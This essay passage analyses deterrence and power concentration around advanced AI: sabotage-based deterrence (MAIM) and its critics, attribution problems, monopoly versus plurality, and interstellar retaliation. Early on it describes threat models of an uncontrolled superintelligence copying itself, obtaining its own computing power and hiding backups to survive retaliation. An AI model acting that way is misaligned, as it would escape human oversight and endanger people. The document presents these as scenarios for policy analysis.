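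Governments could hold each state responsible for AI systems operating from its territory, as Israel held Hamas responsible for rockets from Gaza. Investigators would then need to identify only the country an attack came from, and governments would have a reason to supervise their companies. But the penalty would have to be much milder than for a deliberate attack, because nearly a third of the time it would punish a government that had not ordered the attack.

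Generous and colleagues add that deterrence might make no sense against a powerful AI that no human controls. Sanctions or lawsuits might not deter such a system, and if it could copy itself and obtain its own computing power, even military force might have little effect. They recommend preparing teams and resources to deal with it.

### A superintelligence that could survive retaliation

The case for plurality assumes that the victim can survive an attack, that the attacker has something within reach to lose, and that rivals can watch the places where weapons come from. A superintelligence might make all three assumptions false. It could build factories underground or in space, hide backup copies of itself, and invent weapons that investigators wouldn't recognize. Whoever controlled it could shelter the few people they cared about and accept the loss of everything else, and might even provoke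 a nuclear war between rivals and wait for it to end.

Faster growth makes hidden factories more dangerous. Suppose one starts at a thousandth of a rival's industrial capacity and doubles every month, overtaking the rival after ten months. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, they have a 65 percent chance of finding it in time. If it doubles every week, it overtakes the rival in ten weeks. The inspectors then get only two monthly chances, and their chance of finding it in time falls to 19 percent.

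The scenario is easier to believe if only one side has a superintelligence. If several do, each can search for the others' hidden assets and develop countermeasures. A hidden factory would also need energy and materials and would give off heat. But a small lead might be enough for an attacker if capabilities improved very quickly.

Seth Herd, a writer on AI risk, argues in a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) that defensive measures may work against roughly human-level AI. He doesn't expect them to work against a system that can invent strategies far beyond human ability, so he calls them a stopgap that would gain months to years.

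Rivals could use that time to agree not to build superintelligence, and perhaps let AI systems enforce the agreement. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill suggests that two countries could design all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty between them. Neither side would have to threaten punishment, because its rival's forces would refuse to break the treaty. But each would have to verify the goals of the other's systems, which requires a much better understanding of how AI works internally. Each would also have to be sure the other had no secret army outside the agreement.

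### Should one power hold the weapons?

The main argument against plurality is that the number of developers able to build dangerous AI systems will grow, because better software keeps reducing the cost of training a system of a given ability. If a system costs $1 billion today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $1.4 million in six years. A government trying to keep dangerous systems out of the wrong hands could start by watching a few companies, but would eventually have to watch thousands of small ones.

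Threats of retaliation also become less reliable as more powers hold the weapons. Suppose deterrence between any two powers has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, independently of other pairs. With two powers there is one pair, so the chance of at least one failure in a year is 0.1 percent. With nine powers there are 36 pairs and the chance is 3.5 percent. With a hundred there are 4,950 pairs and the chance is 99 percent. These figures exaggerate the danger if most pairs have no quarrel, but the number of pairs still grows much faster than the number of powers.

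Defensive technology might not solve the problem. An attacker can concentrate on whatever defenders have neglected, such as by releasing two pathogens at once on a country that has prepared for one. otto.barten and Martin point out that defenders can layer several imperfect protections, but this fails if an attacker can take over by succeeding in a single area. They also note that defensive AI has to obey the law, while an attacker's AI can break into computers and spend stolen money. An AI police force could act only after somebody broke a law, and only within its own country.

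These arguments suggest restricting the weapons before they spread. The United States and China might nationalize the most advanced projects, take control of the chip supply and jointly prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. Other people could still use AI for purposes such as developing medicines, but only through systems that refused to design weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the number of nuclear states even though they were enemies, which is an encouraging precedent.

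Defenders of such a monopoly can argue that life under it might be comfortable. If AI made goods very cheap, a ruler who cared even slightly about ordinary people could support them with a tiny fraction of his resources. If only some rulers cared, they could protect everyone else by threatening to retaliate against any colleague who tried to push them aside. But this requires deterrence among several rulers who hold the weapons, so the defense of monopoly relies on power being divided within it. That protection would fail if one ruler could disarm the others in a single move.

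MacAskill thinks a global concentration of power would be especially hard to reverse. Dictators have always died, and foreign competitors have always put pressure on their regimes. An AI that enforced a ruler's constitution wouldn't die, and the regime could store copies of it in many places. To prevent gradual changes, officials could reload the original version and ask it whether the current one was still following its orders. A regime wouldn't need these powers at the start. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill also expects people who become dictators to be crueler than average.

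Nobody can precisely compare the harm of a permanent tyranny with that of a catastrophic attack, but a policy can limit the number of powers that have advanced AI without reducing it to one. Two or three powers that could still punish each other would be much easier to deter than a hundred, and none of them could easily impose its will on the rest of the world. However, they might cooperate against everyone else, or one might gain a decisive lead.

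### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would let one country gain such a lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage states from trying. Rivals could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities.

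In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe MAIM as an analogue of nuclear mutual assured destruction. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM's saboteurs have to act before a rival's AI project succeeds, because afterwards the rival might be too strong to punish. Most of the proposal is therefore deterrence by denial, and only attacks on targets unrelated to AI are punishment.

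Attribution is easy when a government wants to sabotage a rival's AI project, because everyone knows which country a large data center belongs to. It is harder to find out what the computers are doing and how close the project is to success, so sabotage requires something like preventive surveillance between states.

Sabotage also raises a problem of attribution, because it can deter a project's leaders only if they know that somebody sabotaged the project, and why. If engineers blame a corrupted training run on a software bug, the sabotage delays them without deterring anyone. If leaders blame the wrong government, they may retaliate against it. A third country could also sabotage both rivals to start a fight. Covert action makes immediate retaliation less likely, but it sends a less clear message.

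The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence, several of which concern the red line, the action that triggers a response. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects the move from there to superintelligence to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and intervene.

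MIRI replies that it might take much less time, and that a government waiting for this signal would act at the last possible moment. Developers could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more of their research each month so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because a model built to write ordinary software may be good at AI research too, and developers can improve a finished model in ways they didn't foresee.

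AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that computing power, chips and data centers may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Spies who count buildings and chips could miss such a breakthrough. They could also mistake a national cloud computing service for a dangerous project.

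Mistakes could be frequent even with good intelligence. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and a rival's spies flag 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the others. Among 200 projects, they would flag 9 of the 10 real bids and 19 harmless projects, so only 32 percent of the flagged projects would be real bids. Suppose also that the rival government would lose 100 units by ignoring a real bid and 15 by sabotaging a project, including the consequences. It should then sabotage any project with more than a 15 percent chance of being a real bid. It would therefore sabotage all 28 flagged projects, 19 of which would be harmless.

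Each government would know that its rival was reasoning the same way. AI Frontiers describes how this could lead a state to attack first because it expected its own project to be the next target, much as in Bostrom's "safe first strike". Secrecy would increase suspicion, but openness has risks too, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the methods behind it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies a related conflict over security. Companies would have to protect their systems well enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing them, yet poorly enough for rival governments to see inside and sabotage them. Inspections would avoid this conflict, because a company could let in only agreed inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government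 can't credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs inspections to detect. A government could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reasons to resist.

Even well-aimed sabotage might only slow a project down. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can return to an earlier saved version. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress. Slowing both sides equally may not preserve the balance. If one project would take 24 months and the other 30, sabotage that made each take 50 percent longer would increase the leader's advantage from six months to nine.

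A state that expected to dominate the world would probably accept a delay to its AI project. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten punishment beyond the project, which means moving toward war. MIRI therefore recommends intervening much earlier, by limiting advanced chip factories or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Rivals can observe these far more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. Such limits would also delay the benefits of advanced AI.

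*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives a good answer to part of this criticism of *Superintelligence Strategy*. It argues that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a dangerous rival project even if no one had proposed MAIM, so measures that make the threats clearer and more predictable could be better than improvisation. *Against racing to AGI* observes that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, and that deterrence could give states time to solve technical problems. But it warns that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would make any such arrangement temporary.

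The reply makes the stabilizing measures look worthwhile, but it doesn't show that sabotage would be accurate enough to keep the peace. MIRI's earlier limits seem a better foundation, since a government is much less likely to misidentify a chip factory than a training run.

### Deterrence across interstellar distances

The distances between stars would make detection and punishment much slower. Interstellar settlement might begin sooner than most people expect. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The probes could carry AI systems to build an industrial base on arrival.

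Torres argued in a 2018 article in the journal *Futures* that colonizing space could lead to catastrophic wars. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) is Torres's summary of the argument. Separated populations would change their bodies, minds and cultures until they could no longer understand or trust one another. No government could keep order among them, because its police would arrive decades too late. Deterrence would fail too, because with so many civilizations around, a victim couldn't tell which one had attacked it. Torres also expects weapons such as redirected asteroids to develop faster than defenses against them.

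One of the planets Torres mentions is Gliese 581 d, whose star is 20.4 light-years from Earth, although astronomers now doubt that the planet exists. Suppose a colony there launches a weapon at Earth. Light from the launch takes 20.4 years to arrive, and Earth's warning time is the gap between the light's arrival and the weapon's. The table is for a case in which Earth's telescopes see the launch and Earth waits until the weapon hits before replying in kind.

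| Weapon | Reaches Earth after | Warning time | Earth's retaliation arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the speed of light | 81.6 years | 61.2 years | 163 years after the first launch |
| 99 percent of the speed of light | 20.6 years | 75 days | 41 years after the first launch |
| A beam of light | 20.4 years | None | 41 years after the first launch |

If Earth's telescopes see the launch, they also see where it came from, so identifying the attacker may be Earth's easiest problem. But a careful attacker would secretly move the weapon elsewhere before launching it, or disguise it as a natural object. The number of suspects also grows quickly with distance. If colonies are spread evenly and there are 100 within 20 light-years, there are about 800 within 40. Earth couldn't resolve its doubts by questioning the suspects, because a reply from Gliese 581 would arrive almost 41 years after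 Earth sent the question.

Delay weakens retaliation even when the culprit is obvious. If the colony's leaders count a penalty as 2 percent less bad for each year of delay, a penalty of 100 counts as 44 if it arrives after 41 years and as 4 if it arrives after 163. Leaders with ordinary human lifespans could expect to die within those 163 years. MacAskill and the astronomer Ćirković point out that people in the future may live far longer, which would make distant punishment matter more.

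The threat would also be harder to believe. Retaliating after 163 years would be like punishing a country today for something its government did in 1863. The colony might have overthrown the attackers long ago, and killing their descendants would do nothing for the dead on Earth. Earth could make the threat more credible by building an automatic system like the Soviet Perimeter, but such a system could launch by mistake. Earth could then cancel the attack only by sending a signal that overtook the weapon. If the weapon traveled at 99 percent of the speed of light, Earth would have to send the signal within 75 days of launch. It could not recall a beam, because no signal can overtake light.

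Interstellar distance gives a victim one advantage in retaliating. Weapons drifting between the stars with their engines off would probably be even harder to find than submarines, so an attacker could rarely be confident of destroying them all.

Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages within the solar system take only minutes or hours, so a colony on Mars poses no special problem for deterrence. Delays of years or decades resemble those that ancient empires faced. Communication would break down as badly as Torres suggests only at distances of thousands of light-years or more.

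Ćirković also argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in intelligence, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces. They could also destroy whatever an invader wanted to seize. An invader who wanted resources could go elsewhere, since even if colonists had occupied 99 percent of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended. He rejects talk of galaxy-destroying weapons, because tearing the Milky Way apart would take more energy than converting 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release.

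These points count more against conquest than against destruction, because an attacker who wants only to kill doesn't need supply lines. A one-ton object moving at 99 percent of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 130,000 megatons of TNT, many times the combined yield of today's nuclear arsenals. Hitting a planet 20 light-years away would still be difficult, and a civilization spread over many habitats would be much harder to wipe out than one on a single planet.

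Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) questions whether isolated colonies would have any reason to attack. Civilizations that don't compete for resources and rarely communicate have little to gain from war, so a weak threat might be enough to deter them. Torres would answer that even a peaceful colony might attack a neighbor out of fear of what the neighbor could become. Light-speed delay makes such fears harder to settle. The colony at Gliese 581 would always see Earth as it was 20 years earlier, and by the time its weapon arrived, the picture it had at launch would be 41 to 102 years out of date.

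Ćirković adds that if diversity makes war inevitable, the argument also applies to Earth, where technology may produce very different kinds of people living much closer together. Preventing it would require an authority that suppressed people's freedom to change, which he finds repugnant. Critics raise the same objection to a monopoly on dangerous AI.

MacAskill considers a future in which star systems are strongly defense-dominant, so that whoever holds one can keep it indefinitely. Attribution would then matter much less, since defenders who could reliably stop any attack wouldn't need to know who sent it. But Ćirković expects aggressive ideologies to spread by radio signals or self-reproducing software rather than by fleets, so the defenses would have to stop harmful signals and software as well as physical weapons.

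Secure defenses would make the first division of the stars very hard to undo. If each system went to whoever arrived first, the groups with the most power at the start of settlement could keep their advantage indefinitely, as could the richest buyers if governments auctioned the systems. A ruler who mistreated the people of a well-defended system would have little to fear from outsiders, even if they knew exactly what he was doing.
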